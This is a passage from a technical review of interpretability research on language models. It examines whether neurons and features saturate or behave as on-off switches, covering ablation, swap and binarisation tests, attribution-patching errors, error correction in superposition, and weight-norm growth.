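The early German neurons in Pythia separated languages but had little effect, and the same can happen in larger models. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) masked the neurons that LAPE selected for English in Llama 2 7B, and accuracy on an English test stayed at 45.8%. Masking the neurons selected for Vietnamese slightly raised accuracy on a Vietnamese test, from 37.2% to 38.3%.

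Le and Li instead chose neurons by tracing the model's output back through its layers and estimating each neuron's contribution. Masking the neurons chosen for Vietnamese lowered the Vietnamese score to 22.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing. But it also lowered the English score from 45.8% to 35.2%, so these neurons were important but not specific to Vietnamese. The method failed for Chinese, because masking random neurons lowered the Chinese score more than masking the chosen ones.

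None of these studies kept the language the same and varied the amount of evidence for it. The closest is *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025), which measured how much the active neurons overlapped in models given text that mixes two languages. It compared different language pairs, such as those based on French and those based on Chinese, but did not vary the amount of French.

Gurnee and colleagues discuss the question only in theory. They suggest that recognising French may require "many tiny pieces of evidence", and that a model may therefore treat it as a continuous quantity. They also list saturation among the possible functions of an MLP layer. Their experiments can't distinguish between these ideas because they averaged activations over passages of up to 512 tokens, and the language of a passage that long is usually obvious after the first few dozen tokens.

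Like separation, ablation can't show whether a neuron saturates. Removing a neuron that adds 0.1 to its activation for every German cue could hurt predictions on German as much as removing one that does the same but levels off at 1. The two neurons' activations differ only after more than ten cues.

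## Testing whether the strength of an active neuron matters

Ablation can't show whether the model would behave differently if an active neuron were half or twice as strong. To test this, a researcher can add evidence gradually and see where the response flattens, swap one active value for another, or replace all the neuron's values with two constants.

### Adding cues one at a time

The most direct test varies the amount of evidence within one class. A researcher could take a few hundred Python passages of equal length and make versions of each with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 cues, filling the gaps with neutral lines. The lengths should match because an averaging head's output depends on the density of cues. Every version should end in the same token, where the researcher records the neuron's pre-activation, its activation and its effect on the output.

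To measure the effect, the researcher ablates the neuron at each number of cues and records how much the logits of typical Python tokens change. Probabilities would be a poor choice here, since they level off near 1 whatever the neuron does. The three curves together help to locate a ceiling:

| Source of the ceiling | Pre-activation | Activation | Effect on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head that averages over cues | Levels off | Levels off | Levels off |
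| Clamp in the activation function | Keeps rising | Levels off | Levels off |
| Second neuron that cancels the growth | Keeps rising | Keeps rising | Levels off if both are ablated together |
| No ceiling | Keeps rising | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |

Slow growth can look like a ceiling, so it helps to compare how much the activation rises over two fourfold increases in the number of cues, from 1 to 4 and from 16 to 64. The second rise is 16 times the first if the activation is proportional to the number of cues, 4 times the first if it grows with the square root, and equal to the first if it grows with the logarithm. For the averaging head's n / (n + 1), which does have a ceiling, the second rise is about 0.14 times the first.

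The curves for individual passages matter as well as the average. If a neuron jumps from 0 to 1 at the third cue in some passages and at the tenth in others, the average rises gradually even though the neuron never takes an intermediate value.

A researcher can also vary the activation directly, for example by fixing it at various multiples of its usual value, to see whether the response of the rest of the model levels off. In an interim report on GPT-2 small, Stefan Heimersheim (2024) ran a similar test on the whole residual stream. He rotated the vector at the last token of ten-token texts, near the start of the model, by increasing amounts in random directions. The predictions barely changed for about the first 40 degrees and then changed sharply. This plateau did not appear when he started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones.

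In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built more realistic artificial vectors by combining features from a sparse autoencoder. The plateaus around real vectors were still flatter, even when the artificial vectors matched the real ones in how rare and how similar their features were.

These plateaus suggest that GPT-2 is insensitive to small disturbances, but Heimersheim warns that they could have trivial explanations, such as the model behaving oddly on unnatural inputs. A random step also changes many features slightly, so the model could be insensitive to such steps and still respond to every change in the strength of a single feature.

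### Swapping one active value for another

The swap test checks whether the model uses the variation that remains among a neuron's active values. The researcher replaces the neuron's activation on one Python passage with its activation on another and measures the rise in loss. The researcher then compares this with the rise from switching the neuron off, which means setting it to its average activation on prose. If switching it off raises the loss by 0.100 and swapping raises it by only 0.004, the exact strength seems to matter little.

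However, a small ratio can also mean that the active values are close together. Suppose the extra loss grows with the square of the change in activation, the neuron is at 0 when off, and its active values have mean m and standard deviation s. The expected ratio for random swaps is then

2s² / (m² + s²)

If s is a quarter of m, the ratio is 0.12, even though the model responds to every difference in strength. A ratio far below the formula's value suggests that something after the neuron flattens the differences. Swapping between passages with 4 and 60 cues is a harder test than swapping at random.

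Swaps can also make strength look more important than it is. The two cancelling neurons described earlier add up to 1 whether the evidence is 12 or 60. But moving only the first neuron's value from the stronger passage to the weaker one makes the total 59 − 10 = 49, which could badly damage the predictions. Moving both values keeps the total at 1, so neurons that write along the same direction need to be swapped together.

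If the sign of a gated neuron's activation depends on whether a keyword is likely to come next, randomly swapping activations between tokens will often reverse the sign. The loss will then rise for a reason unrelated to the amount of evidence for Python. Swapping only between tokens in similar grammatical positions reduces this problem.

### Replacing all values with two constants

Binarisation replaces every activation of a neuron below a cutoff with one constant and every activation above it with another. If the model's loss hardly changes, the strength of the activation matters little beyond whether the neuron is on or off.

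Even a fully graded neuron can do fairly well on this test. Suppose its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the extra loss again grows with the square of the error. Replacing values below 0.5 with 0.25 and the rest with 0.75 avoids 75% of the extra loss caused by fixing the neuron at its average. For values that follow a bell curve, the best two constants avoid 64%. A researcher therefore needs a result well above these figures before calling a neuron binary.

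Gao and colleagues binarised the circuits they had extracted from weight-sparse transformers. They did this because a feature's strength can vary widely, so a full explanation has to account for the strength or show that it doesn't matter. They binarised every node in a circuit, meaning every neuron, every entry of a query, key or value, and every entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. For each node, they used the following procedure:

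1. Find the smallest and largest activations, and try cutoffs one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way between them.
2. For each cutoff, set a low level ℓ to the average of the values below it and a high level r to the average of the values above it. Keep the pair that harms the task least.
3. During training, gradually turn the node's output from an exact copy of its input into a step function, which gives ℓ below the midpoint of ℓ and r, and r above it.

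In between, the output is a mixture of the original value and a sigmoid curve that becomes steeper as a temperature t falls. The curve always leaves the values ℓ and r unchanged. The temperature follows

t = (1 − progress)^5

It starts at 1 and drops to 0.24 after a quarter of training, 0.03 after half and 0.001 after three quarters, so the node is close to a step function for much of training. Lowering it gradually helps because a step function is flat on both sides of the jump, so gradient-based training has no slope to follow.

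Setting the initial cutoffs from the smallest and largest values makes them sensitive to outliers. If a neuron outputs about 0 on prose and 1 on code but reaches 10 on one odd token, the three cutoffs are 2.5, 5 and 7.5, and all of them put ordinary code in the same group as prose.

Gao and colleagues were often able to binarise a task's circuit. Among models with the same number of nonzero weights, those with more total parameters tended to have circuits that were easier to binarise, although the results were very noisy. This is weak evidence about larger models in general, because the extra parameters were all zeros, which gave the model more neurons to spread its connections over but no additional connections.

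Making a circuit smaller and making it easier to binarise also seem to be different goals. With the total number of parameters fixed, having fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but harder to binarise.

The conditions favoured binarisation in two ways. Each of the 20 tasks was a choice between two continuations, and the models kept only about the largest quarter of activations and set the rest to zero, which gave many nodes an exact "off" value. But binarising all nodes at once is a strict test, since a single graded node can ruin the result for a circuit whose other nodes are binary.

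Some nodes did seem hard to reduce to two values, such as the three-valued nesting-depth signal in the bracket-counting circuit. A cutoff between the two upper values would be enough to choose between `]` and `]]`, but it would erase the difference between being in a flat list and being outside one. Whether a node is binary can therefore depend on the task.

Other nodes, especially entries of attention keys, grew steadily along the text so that heads would attend more to recent tokens. Replacing such a node's values with two constants could only divide the text into an earlier and a later part. These nodes are graded but still easy to understand, so failing the binarisation test doesn't make a node uninterpretable. The observations come from informal inspection, and there is no count of how many nodes failed the test.

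### When values should be interchangeable

The swap and binarisation tests are related to *causal scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of neural networks. If two values of a node have the same meaning under an explanation, exchanging them shouldn't affect the model's performance. In an example from Gao and colleagues, someone claims that a neuron is above some level exactly when the current token is a variable containing a string. If the claim is right, any value above that level that occurs in normal use should work as well as any other.

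Binarising a node is a weaker test than randomly swapping its active values, because it replaces each active value with a typical one instead of an arbitrary one. If the extra loss grows with the square of the change, random swaps add twice as much loss on average as replacing every active value with the mean. Swapping can also detect a problem that averaging misses. In a node with three levels, the mean of the upper two may be a value the node never takes.

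Causal scrubbing also requires that replacing the value of a node outside the explanation with any value it takes on ordinary text doesn't affect performance. Gao and colleagues instead fixed such nodes at their averages, which is an easier test to pass. They report that their models met the requirement of interchangeable values on some tasks but not all, and describe the results as "signs of life".

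### Ablating and doubling

Switching a feature off and doubling its strength change the residual stream by the same amount in opposite directions. If the model's output depends mainly on whether the feature is present, switching it off should raise the loss more than doubling it. Jack Lindsey tested this in a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each feature, he sampled places where it was active, multiplied its strength by either 0 or 2, and measured the average rise in the model's loss.

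Giglemiani and colleagues report in their summary that ablating a feature did significantly more harm than doubling it. This asymmetry would arise if the model levels off the feature's effect, but it can also arise without any ceiling. Suppose a feature correctly raises the odds of a token from 1:1 to 9:1, or its probability from 50% to 90%. Ablating the feature returns the probability to 50% and raises the average loss by 0.37. Doubling it raises the odds to 81:1, or a probability of 98.8%, and raises the average loss by only 0.13.

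Only the probability saturates in this example. Comparing logits would be more informative, because if a feature has a linear effect, ablating it and doubling it change the logits by equal and opposite amounts. Even then, the rescaling of the residual stream could weaken the effect of doubling.

Lindsey also found that dampening a feature changed the predictions almost as much as ablating it. This is evidence against an on-off account in which all that matters is whether a feature exceeds some low threshold, since a dampened feature would often still exceed it. If there is a ceiling above which extra strength has no effect, the results fit better with one close to the feature's usual strength. However, the results are averages over all kinds of features, and near-binary ones could behave differently.

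### Why gradients miss saturated neurons

All of these tests require running the model again for each change, which is too expensive for screening every neuron. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a model from Google DeepMind. Researchers therefore often use *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of each change from the slope, or gradient, of the output:

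estimated effect = change in activation × slope of the output with respect to that activation

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all neurons at once. But the slope describes only very small changes, and it is close to zero on a plateau.

The Python example shows how large the error can be. Four cues that each add 2.08 bring the log-odds to 5.37, where the probability of Python is 0.995. The slope of the sigmoid there is p(1 − p), or 0.0046. Removing all four cues lowers the log-odds by 8.32, so the slope gives an estimated fall in probability of 0.0046 × 8.32, or 0.04. The probability actually falls by 0.95, back to 0.05.

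Removing the cues one at a time doesn't solve the problem, even with exact ablations. Removing any single cue lowers the probability by 0.03, because the other three are nearly sufficient. The four separate effects add up to 0.12, far below their joint effect.

Each cue in this example adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so the slope's prediction would be exact if we measured the log-odds instead of the probability. That works only when the final probability causes the plateau. If an attention head or a pair of neurons causes it, the slope of the log-odds is also close to zero.

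Ranking neurons by gradient therefore favours those that are still responding to evidence over those that have saturated. For example, a neuron that detects Python code might look unimportant on the passages that are most clearly Python, because it is saturated there. A large gap between the gradient's estimate and the measured effect of ablation suggests that some part of the model is saturated, but doesn't show which part.

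### Corrections and their costs

*Integrated gradients* replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced it with a function that levels off:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so a gradient gives x no credit at all. The remedy is to choose a baseline x′, such as the passage without cues, and move in a straight line from there to the actual input x. The credit for input i is

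(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average slope with respect to input i along the line

The credits always add up to the true change in the output, a property called completeness. In the Python example, they sum to 0.95, and each of the four equal cues gets a quarter of that total. Five evenly spaced points along the line are enough to get within 0.01 of the correct total.

Attribution methods can divide credit differently among the same inputs. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1. Another standard method averages each input's effect over the possible orders of adding the inputs, and gives each half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

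They recommend 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input, and applying the method separately to each part of a language model takes much more computation. Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that applying it to every attention head with only ten points takes about 25 GPU-days per task in models with 8 billion parameters or more.

A straight line can also waste points on plateaus, where the output barely changes. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined one connection in a model completing sentences with the right name. With five points, the slope was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the line. Their method instead uses the model's gradients to choose each step, aiming for regions where the output changes. On GPT-2 models, this made the extracted circuits up to 17.7% more faithful to the full model. However, the method multiplies the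 average slope along its curved path by the straight-line change in activation, so the credits may no longer add up to the true effect.

AtP*, the method of Kramár and colleagues, handles saturated attention with less computation. The head described earlier puts a weight of 0.998 on a token when the evidence is 4, and 0.002 when it is 1. Extrapolating from the slope at 4 gives a drop in weight of only 0.03 for this change. AtP* instead calculates the new attention weight exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the model. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two extra forward passes. But it corrects only the softmax directly after the query or key, so a plateau elsewhere can still make its estimates wrong.

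AtP* also addresses errors that arise when a neuron's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron's direct effect on the output is 1.00 and its indirect effect through later layers is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total falls to 0.01, and the neuron looks ten times less important than it is. AtP* runs one backward pass for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

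More recently, Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the rest of the network, not the neuron's own activation function. In three model families, the curvature of the output was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Their correction adds a term for the curvature of the whole network, which is ½ × δ² × curvature for a single activation that changes by δ. For large changes, they divide δ into several steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at each one.

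In the four-cue example, the methods give these results:

| Method | Predicted fall in probability | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Slope only | 0.04 | 1 |
| Slope and curvature, one step | 0.20 | 2 |
| Slope and curvature, five steps | 0.97 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients, five points | 0.95 | 5 |
| True fall | 0.95 | – |

A one-step correction isn't enough here because the curvature on the plateau is also small. On a perfectly flat plateau, such as f(x) at x = 2, the slope and curvature are both zero, so the correction changes nothing.

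The results in real models are also mixed. Zhang and Wang compared each method with exact patching on the five components that mattered most, and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Slope only | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
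| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too expensive |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling a fact | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | Too expensive |

The correction works well for choosing names in GPT-2 and Llama, but a single step more than doubles the error in Pythia-410M, where the changes in activation are too large for the correction to work. On factual recall, even five steps leave most of the error. The gains are small (2% to 7%) for the activations of MLP neurons, compared with 56% to 67% for their pre-activations.

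Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term to decide which estimates need correcting. They divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the slope's estimate, and flag the estimate if the ratio is above about 0.3. In the four-cue example, the ratio is about 4. In Pythia-410M, this rule flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were off by that much.

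Kramár and colleagues rank components by their estimated effect, then check the highest-ranked ones with exact patching. This removes false positives, but a saturated neuron with an estimate near zero would rank too low to be checked. They therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components and use the results to bound how large any missed effect is likely to be.

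## Separating evidence, noise removal and weight growth as causes

Finding that a neuron levels off doesn't explain why. One possible reason, from the log-odds argument, is that further cues stop changing the prediction. The plateau could also remove interference from other features, or it could be a side effect of weights growing during training. Several of these causes may act on the same neuron, but they lead to different expectations about when it levels off and how sharply.

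### How much interference to expect

Suppose a vector with d dimensions stores many yes-or-no features, each with a random direction of length 1, and k of them are active. Projecting the vector onto a feature's direction gives a reading near 1 if the feature is active and near 0 if it isn't. Two random directions overlap by about 1/√d, with either sign. The overlaps with the active features partly cancel, so the interference in a reading has a standard deviation of about

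√(k/d)

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this figure to work out how many dimensions a network needs.

With 16 active features in 1,024 dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.125. A threshold at 0.5 is four standard deviations from both 0 and 1, so interference pushes a reading across it about 3 times in 100,000. If the vector stores 10,000 features, that gives about 0.3 false positives per input. Misses are much rarer, at about 0.0005 per input, because only 16 features are active. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduces false positives to 0.008 and increases misses to 0.011, so total errors per input fall from 0.32 to 0.02.

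Real features may interfere more than this because they don't occur independently. A typical overlap in the example is 0.031, so 16 overlaps with the same sign add up to the original threshold of 0.5. Li and colleagues consider a layer that has to detect every pair of active features. They prove that the number of dimensions needed grows with k² instead of k if an adversary can choose which features are active.

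### Why removing noise can create a ceiling

Removing interference means estimating a feature's true strength from a noisy reading y. The best estimate depends on which strengths are possible. If the feature is always 0 or 1 and the interference follows a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives these log-odds that the feature is active in the example:

64 × (y − 0.5) − 6.4

The factor 64 is 1 divided by 0.125², and −6.4 is the prior log-odds when 16 of 10,000 features are active. The sigmoid of this total is the best estimate of the feature's strength. If the strengths instead follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best estimate is always 98.5% of the reading.

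| Reading | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, yes-or-no feature | 0.00 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| Best estimate, graded feature | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 1.28 |

The estimate for the yes-or-no feature has a floor, a steep rise around 0.6 and a ceiling, while the estimate for the graded feature is a straight line. A graded feature that is usually absent would need a floor to remove weak readings, but not a ceiling. The ceiling comes from assuming that the feature has only one "on" value.

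Noise removal therefore uses the same mathematics as the argument about cues. But with noise, the reading varies because the text contains unrelated features that overlap with the Python direction, not because it contains more signs of Python.

### Networks that round their features

Several theoretical papers use rounding to show how a network could compute with features in superposition. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study networks that carry out many logical operations on overlapping features, such as checking whether two features are both present. Each operation adds some error, and over many layers the errors could grow exponentially. To prevent this, they insert a correction layer after each layer of logic. Its basic component is

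3 × (ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3))

This is the pair of cancelling neurons described earlier, with different thresholds. It turns readings of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 into 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. Hänni and colleagues prove that a network of width d with these layers can emulate logical circuits about d^1.5 wide, ignoring logarithmic factors.

However, features share units in the correction layer. Each feature adds 1 or −1 to a random set of units, so without noise every unit would hold a whole number. Copies of the component above combine into a staircase function that rounds each unit to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. This works if the noise in the unit is below 1/3. Each staircase uses eight ReLU neurons.

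With the numbers from the example, each feature would use about 8 of the 1,024 units, and each unit would help represent about 78 features. A histogram of one unit's activations could have five peaks, none of them specific to Python. A network could therefore remove noise thoroughly without having any neuron that looks like a saturating Python detector.

The construction would also fail at this size. Each unit sums about 78 readings with random signs, and each reading has noise of 0.125, so the unit's noise is about 1.1, far above the limit of 1/3. The proof covers the limit of very wide networks, which is the only place the advantage appears.

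*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) removes the noise completely. The network reads a feature by averaging over the neurons assigned to it. Readings of absent features stay close to zero, so a threshold at 1/2 recovers every feature exactly. A few ReLU steps then send values below 1/2 to 0 and values near 1 to 1. Because no error remains, the network can repeat the procedure over any number of layers.

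The basic version of this construction allows only two active features at a time. Allowing v active features multiplies the resources it needs by about v × 2^v, which is roughly a million for v = 16. Adler and Shavit note that a later study found one of their techniques in small trained networks. But that technique sends the inputs of a logical operation to the same set of neurons, so the finding isn't evidence that trained networks round.

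Li and colleagues calculate how many dimensions a single layer of thresholds needs. They distinguish between making the expected number of errors close to zero and making every output correct on almost every input. Their formulas hold in the limit of many active features, so they are only a rough guide to the example with 16 active features out of 10,000:

| Task | Dimensions, halfway threshold | Dimensions, best threshold |
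|---|---|---|
| Read every feature correctly | 1,180 | 710 |
| Detect every pair correctly | 2,830 | 2,060 |
| Detect pairs with almost no expected errors | 3,070 | 2,170 |

The example's 1,024 dimensions are too few with a threshold of 0.5 but enough with a better threshold, which agrees with the error counts above. Detecting pairs takes two to three times as many dimensions.

The two standards for pairs differ because errors come in clusters. One absent feature with an unusually high reading can cause false detections in many pairs at once. In one simulation with 1,024 active features and an extremely large number of stored ones, none of the 4,096 trials had an error, yet the expected number of errors was 2.8 × 10^19. Nearly all of that average came from rare cases with huge numbers of errors, so an average error count can greatly exaggerate how often a network makes mistakes.

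All of these theories assume Boolean features, which are either 0 or 1. They show that rounding would help a network with such features, but not that language models have them. Hänni and colleagues consider it plausible that real networks often use features with more than two values or continuous values. They also leave open whether most features are sparse.

### Stable regions

If a model corrects errors, small changes to its activations should hardly affect its output. Heimersheim found plateaus where this holds in the GPT-2 experiment described earlier. Later studies examined larger models and investigated what the plateaus depend on.

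In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two residual stream vectors, each from the last token of a different prompt after the first layer, and moved from one to the other in 50 steps. At each step, they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final residual stream had moved. They tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

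Between two prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in", the output of Qwen2-0.5B stayed nearly constant, jumped, then stayed nearly constant again. Between prompts with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", it changed at a steady rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions, while similar prompts probably share one. Probabilities reaching their limit can't explain the plateaus, because Janiak and colleagues measured the output before the model computed probabilities.

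The researchers then repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while models with random weights responded almost linearly. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models gave similar results, but Gemma did not.

This experiment located the effect only in the network as a whole. Hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign between two prompts, although the output seemed to cross only one boundary. The jump therefore isn't the switching point of a single neuron. Changing the prompt also changes many features at once, so the result doesn't show whether any particular feature has a ceiling.

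### Are feature directions special?

A model could be insensitive to all small changes without treating features differently from noise. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether a model responds more strongly to a change along one feature's direction than to a change along a mixture of two features' directions. A model that rounds features should respond more strongly to the single feature, because a mixture gives each feature only a weak reading.

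They rotated the residual stream vector at layer 2, at the last token of 30 five-token texts, and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. They computed one set of candidate feature directions by averaging the difference in activations between matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", over at least 30 pairs for each concept. The 33 concepts included ten natural languages and nine programming languages.

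For each pair of directions, they found how far they had to rotate the vector, towards either direction or a mixture, before the response crossed a set level. If a and b are the amounts of the two directions, each divided by the amount that reaches this level alone, the boundary fits

a^p + b^p = 1

With p = 2, the boundary is a circle, and a mixture has the same effect as a single direction of the same size. With a larger p, the mixture has to be bigger than the single direction to have the same effect.

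| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p |
|---|---|
| From matched sentences | 2.42 |
| From a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 |
| Chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 |
| Average differences between random texts | 2.05 |
| Main directions of variation | 2.03 |
| Random | 2.03 |

The random-text differences are the most useful comparison because researchers construct them the same way as the sentence directions, but without a shared concept. The results for matched sentences also held in five other models. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated these directions towards random ones, the median p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

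The effect is consistent but small. With p = 2.42, an equal mixture has to be only 6% larger than a single direction to have the same effect, compared with 41% if the model had a completely separate threshold for each feature. Imperfect directions may be part of the reason the effect is small. In a toy model that removes noise from known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions and fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were moderately misaligned.

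This experiment also measured the combined response of all later layers, not the responses of individual neurons. The researchers acknowledge that the sensitivity could come from learned robustness or from a tendency to push unusual activations back towards normal ones. The test also mostly added features that the text didn't contain, so it provides better evidence about whether weak signals are blocked than about whether strong ones are capped.

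### Basins around natural activations

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, tested whether the plateaus are specific to activations from real text. They drew a circle centered on the origin that passed through an activation, and sent every point on it through one or more layers of Llama, OLMo 3 or Qwen 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then measured how much the layers changed each vector's length and how fast the output moved along the circle.

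Synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones served as a comparison. On a circle through two real activations, a region of fast movement, or ridge, usually separated the two. Synthetic pairs usually had no such ridge between them. Ridge height distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model. (AUROC is the probability that a random real pair scores higher than a random synthetic pair, so 0.5 is chance.) The layers also treated synthetic activations increasingly like real ones as the activations passed through the network, which suggests that correction is spread across many layers.

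Finlayson and colleagues also found separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek, and the English basin covered a much larger range of angles than the other two. They used the basins to improve steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. When they chose the vector's strength so that each activation landed in the Chinese basin, the model produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens than it did with a fixed strength.

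The language basins are the result closest to near-binary features, because they suggest that a language direction has a few preferred regions instead of a smooth scale. But the experiment moved activations directly instead of adding German or Chinese words one at a time. The researchers attribute error correction mainly to the MLP layers, and in some experiments they removed nearly all the context to limit the role of attention. This evidence doesn't identify which MLP neurons are responsible.

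### How weight growth can cause saturation

Some units could saturate simply because training makes the weights larger. Merrill (2021) explains this with a sigmoid neuron in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*. If the neuron's pre-activation is 0.5, its output is 0.62. Multiplying all the weights by 10 raises the pre-activation to 5 and the output to 0.993. The same scaling lowers the output from 0.38 to 0.007 when the pre-activation starts at −0.5. As the weights grow further, the neuron approaches a step function that outputs only 0 or 1.

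A *saturated network* is the limit of this process for a whole network. If f(x; θ) is the output for input x and weights θ, the saturated network computes the limit of

f(x; cθ) as c → ∞

In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) examined 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a 220-million-parameter model. The overall size of its weights grew with the square root of the number of training steps, so four times as many steps doubled it. The direction of the weight vector changed less and less. They also prove that a network approaches its saturated version if all its weights grow without limit at the same rate.

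To measure how close trained models were to saturation, Merrill and colleagues multiplied all the weights by 1,000 and compared each layer's activations before and after using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In the final layer, the similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet but 0.65 for RoBERTa, whose second-to-last layer reached 0.94. Small language models with 38 million parameters reached 1.00. Randomly initialised models scored close to zero, except for T5.

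These scores don't show that MLP neurons have a ceiling. Multiplying the weights of a ReLU neuron with no bias by 1,000 also multiplies its output by 1,000, so a layer of such neurons would score exactly 1 on this test even though none of them levels off. Larger weights make SiLU and GELU more like ReLU, with a sharper threshold near zero but still no upper limit. For example, if a SiLU neuron's weights become ten times as large, its output changes from −0.27 to −0.0005 when the original pre-activation was −1, and from 0.73 to 10 when it was 1.

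### Where weight growth matters in transformers

In current transformers, weight growth is more likely to cause saturation in attention, because softmax outputs are limited to between 0 and 1. The head described earlier gave a relevant token an attention weight of 0.12 when the evidence was 2 and 0.88 when it was 3. Doubling the query and key weights quadruples the scores. If the sink's score also quadruples, the attention weights become 0.0003 and 0.9997, so the head behaves much more like a switch.

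Heads that average over cues can change in a similar way. Suppose each `yield` scores 1 higher than the start token. One `yield` then produces 73% of the maximum output, and three produce 89%. If the difference in scores grows to 4, one `yield` produces 98%. The head now levels off after one cue, although one cue made Python only 30% likely in the earlier example. Weight growth can therefore make a head level off before the evidence is sufficient.

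However, if the scores are exactly equal, the head keeps averaging as the weights grow. After Merrill and colleagues saturated small models trained on newspaper text, most heads attended either to about one position or to about 41, the average number available. The averaging head in OpenAI's bracket circuit belongs to the second group.

Several parts of modern training limit this process. The rescaling step before each layer cancels growth in the overall size of the residual stream, so only growth in the weights after that step can sharpen a head or gate. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, counteracts growth directly. Merrill also points out that the weights stop growing at a finite size if the training steps shrink exponentially. The T5 result therefore doesn't imply that a current model ends up close to its saturated version.

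The account applies most directly to units with an upper limit, such as sigmoid gates, attention weights and the LSTM gates that Karpathy and colleagues measured.

### What the accounts predict

The predictions below are for a single feature, such as Python, when one condition changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Sufficient evidence | Noise removal | Weight growth | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
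| More cues | Output levels off when the feature is nearly certain | Output levels off when the reading is clearly above the interference | Output may level off earlier, and more abruptly as weights grow | In final answers, but not in neurons |
| More unrelated noise | No specific prediction | Output stays constant up to a limit, then jumps | Output is stable except near the switching point | In whole networks |
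| Longer training | Little change once the model predicts the feature well | Plateaus sharpen while the model is still adding features | Plateaus sharpen for as long as the relevant weights grow | In whole networks, without separating the causes |
| More features in the same space | No change | Stronger rounding and higher thresholds | No change if the weights stay the same size | In a toy model |

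The persona experiment by Bigelow and colleagues tested cues, and its plateau came from the limit on probabilities. No study has added cues for one feature and tracked a neuron while holding the interference constant. The German neuron would be a good candidate for such a study, because removing it has a large effect on the loss.

Varying crowding, the number of features a model has to store at a given width, would be the clearest test of noise removal, because the other accounts predict no change. In the example, storing 100,000 features instead of 10,000 moves the best threshold from 0.60 to 0.64. In the toy model of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, p was higher with 16 features per neuron than with four or eight. Repeating this in a language model would require training several models of the same width that have to store different numbers of features.

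The sharpening that Janiak and colleagues observed during training fits both noise removal and weight growth. One test could separate them by enlarging an early checkpoint's query and key weights to their size at the end of training. If the plateaus became as sharp as in the final model, weight growth would be enough to explain the sharpening. If they stayed blurred, the model must have learned something else later in training.

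## Describing on-off features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of candidate features from a model's activations, whereas most of the experiments so far start with a neuron or direction that a researcher has already chosen. Researchers then give each SAE feature a short label, such as "Python docstrings". Labeling a feature this way treats it as either on or off, although the SAE computes a strength for it on every token.

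### How an SAE encodes an activation

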